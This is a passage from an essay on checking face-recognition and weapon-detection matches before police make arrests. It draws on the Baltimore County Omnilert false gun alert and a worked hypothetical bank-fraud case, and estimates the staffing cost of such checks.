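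This search takes hours of work and intrudes on the privacy of people who have done nothing, but an arrest is a much greater intrusion. If the search neither implicates nor clears the suspect, as might have happened in Gatlin's case, he should stay free until police find independent evidence connecting him with the crime.

A witness should see a lineup only after that, because witnesses too often pick a lookalike that the software has found. Memories fade during the wait, but police can reduce this problem by taking a full description before they run the search. The description also gives the second officer something to compare the suspect with.

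### What the judge and the auditors need

A warrant request should include what a judge needs to catch a mistake: the picture, the size of the gallery, the threshold, the score, the other candidates, both examiners' notes and everything the second officer found. Preparing the request takes little time if the software has kept a record. Judges may spend only minutes on a request, so the evidence against the match should be on the first page.

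Logs help prevent repeated mistakes. Gibb and Riemen recommend software that stores every step of an examination, and an agency should also record how each lead ended. Otherwise its staff will forget the leads that an alibi disproved and remember only the successful arrests. An audit has to be large to be reassuring, because even if it finds no wrong arrests among 100, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

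Agencies can also slip known false matches into an examiner's ordinary work, provided they are difficult enough. Scurich and Albright describe commercial tests for firearms examiners, who usually make errors on 1% or less of the items. The president of the company behind the tests has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. In a 2023 test, three of the four bullets came from a different gun of a similar type to the reference gun. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 19% of these comparisons. An agency that tests its face examiners with easy pairs could likewise overestimate their skill.

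### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Designing a check is pointless if a negative result doesn't stop the police. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert, software that looks for guns in school camera footage, flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who had been eating a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. A lawsuit alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%, as Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?*. The company's staff looked at the picture and passed it on.

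The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". According to the complaint, police pointed guns at four teenagers, handcuffed them and searched them.

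The reviewers were quick and correct, but other people could still act on the original alert. Fifteen people had received it, according to the local news outlet The Banner, which summarised an investigation by the state's inspector general for education. School staff outside the safety office were meant to treat alerts as information only. The principal opened this one from a text message and enlarged the picture. The inspector general found that doing so on a phone could hide the cancellation. When the warning reached officers, it no longer sounded like an unconfirmed automated guess.

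Fewer than 1% of the alerts the school system received over two years required a call to the police. In their lawsuit, the students cite the investigation as evidence that more than 99% of the alerts were false. This overstates the finding because, as Matthews points out, some alerts involved replica weapons. Still, an unconfirmed alert was a poor reason to send armed officers.

A cancellation should replace the alert on every device, and nobody should be able to send police without first reaching the person who reviewed the alert. The four teenagers, who sued on 17 November 2026, want a court to bar the county from using such software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people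 receive alerts and have staff view them in an app instead of text messages. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety told The Banner that the county had no false positives, but he also talked about tracking down pupils with toy weapons, so he may define the term narrowly.

A face match can spread from one police force to others, as when one anonymous search led three Maryland forces to suspect Kimberlee Williams. Any reviewer should be able to close a lead for every force that has received it, and reopening it should require new evidence. Someone must also be able to undo an arrest quickly, which the detective in Porcha Woodruff's case could not do.

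### An invented bank fraud, hour by hour

Suppose a woman used a fake ID to withdraw $9,000 from a bank at 2:10 p.m. on a weekday three weeks ago. The police have a gallery of a million faces and follow the full procedure:

| Time | Who | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | Detective | Gets the original video from the bank and a description from the cashier, who remembers a tall woman |
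| 10:00 | First examiner | Rejects the photograph on the fake ID, which may show someone else, and accepts a clear frame from the video. Notes a mole on the left cheek, then starts the search |
| 10:30 | First examiner | Receives four faces in random order without scores, and picks Dana Holt |
| 11:30 | Second examiner | Receives the same four faces and two of women who were in prison that day. Also picks Holt, but notes that her photograph shows no mole |
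| 12:00 | Supervisor | Unseals the scores and assigns a second officer to look for evidence against the match |
| 1:00 p.m. | Second officer | Finds that Holt lives 400 miles away and is 5 feet 2 inches tall. A licence photograph from last year shows no mole |
| 2:00 p.m. | Second officer | Calls Holt, who says she was working at a pharmacy and agrees to let police see her records |
| 4:00 p.m. | Second officer | Receives the pharmacy's time records, which show Holt at work from 8:00 to 4:30 on the day of the fraud |
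| Tuesday, 10:00 | Second officer | Learns from Holt's bank that someone used her card in a café near the pharmacy at 1:55 p.m. that day, and sees Holt on the café's video |
| 10:30 | Supervisor | Closes the lead, logs a false match and tells both examiners |

Both examiners wrongly approved the match, although they worked blind and had a clear picture. Suppose their approval left a 50% chance that Holt was the culprit. If the pharmacy's records were as strong as Jason Killinger's documents in the earlier example, they would cut that chance to about 4%. The café's video then confirmed that Holt was not the culprit. The whole check took about 25 hours and perhaps seven hours of staff time. Angela Lipps spent more than five months in jail before similar records cleared her.

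The same procedure can strengthen the case for a correct match. Suppose Holt's bank records had shown a hotel bill near the defrauded bank the night before the fraud. If one culprit in three would leave such a trace, but only one in 3,000 innocent people who live 400 miles away, the odds that Holt was the culprit would rise from even to 1,000 to 1. Police could then show the cashier a lineup and ask for a warrant, while telling the judge about the missing mole.

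### When police have only minutes

An emergency usually leaves time for some review. In Baltimore County, three people reviewed a suspected gun in two minutes. If a camera films a man stabbing a stranger at 6 p.m. and the software returns a candidate at 7, police can't wait for a bank to open, but they can check within minutes whether the candidate was in custody at 6, whether newer photographs of him show a tattoo the attacker lacks, and whether his height fits what witnesses remember.

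A second look at the face can be quick too. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, super-recognisers took about three minutes per comparison and did roughly as well as forensic examiners. But nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were highly confident claims that two different people were the same, and the examiners made no such errors. So a super-recogniser can help decide where to send officers, but shouldn't assure a judge that the match is right.

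While colleagues run these checks, officers can watch the man's home. If he is there, watching him protects the public almost as well as arresting him, and it may produce independent evidence, such as a bloodstained jacket he throws away. Keeping two officers there around the clock takes 48 hours of police time a day, so it makes sense only for serious crimes.

An interview takes much less work and gives an innocent person the chance to explain where he was. But it also warns a guilty person, who may flee or destroy evidence. So police should prefer an interview when the suspect isn't dangerous and someone else holds the evidence safely, as a bank does in a bank fraud case.

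A brief stop falls between an interview and an arrest. In the United States it requires only reasonable suspicion, which a good match might supply. A stop helps most when officers know what to look for, such as a cut on the attacker's hand. If the software has recognised someone with an open warrant, a stop can also confirm his identity. But a stop can be dangerous. One of Peterson and colleagues' concerns about the technology is that a match may prompt officers to act immediately. Officers should at least be told that the match is unconfirmed, which the officers at Kenwood apparently were not.

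Police may still have to arrest the man before the check is finished if he is likely to hurt someone, they can't keep him in sight, and nothing they have found contradicts the match. They would also need probable cause. The second officer should keep checking after the arrest and be able to get him released. A US judge must normally review probable cause within 48 hours of an arrest without a warrant, about twice as long as it took to clear Dana Holt.

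### Would police still use the software?

Detroit's face recognition searches fell to nine a year, which suggests that strict rules can make detectives lose interest in the software. If other departments reacted the same way, some culprits the software could have found would go free. But the checks don't have to take much time.

Suppose a department pursues 100 leads, of which 31 are correct, as with the loose threshold in the earlier example. Checking them all would take 700 hours at seven hours each. If the first two hours exposed half of the false matches, the total would fall to about 530 hours, or 17 hours for each culprit. New York's police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in the first five years, or about 576 a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At 17 hours per arrest, the checks would take fewer than 10,000 hours a year. About six full-time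 employees could do that work, in a department with more than 30,000 officers. Its detectives presumably do some of it already.

The burden also shrinks as matches become more accurate. If 97 of 100 leads were correct, police would spend about seven hours per culprit. Small departments would still struggle, but several could share a pair of examiners. Detectives could also drop a lead as soon as one of the quick checks contradicted it.

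For a minor theft, a department may be unwilling to spend even seven hours checking a match. It can then keep the lead on file in case other evidence turns up, instead of making an arrest. The police still have a name they did not have before, and a case too minor for a day of checking does not justify the risk of jailing the wrong person.
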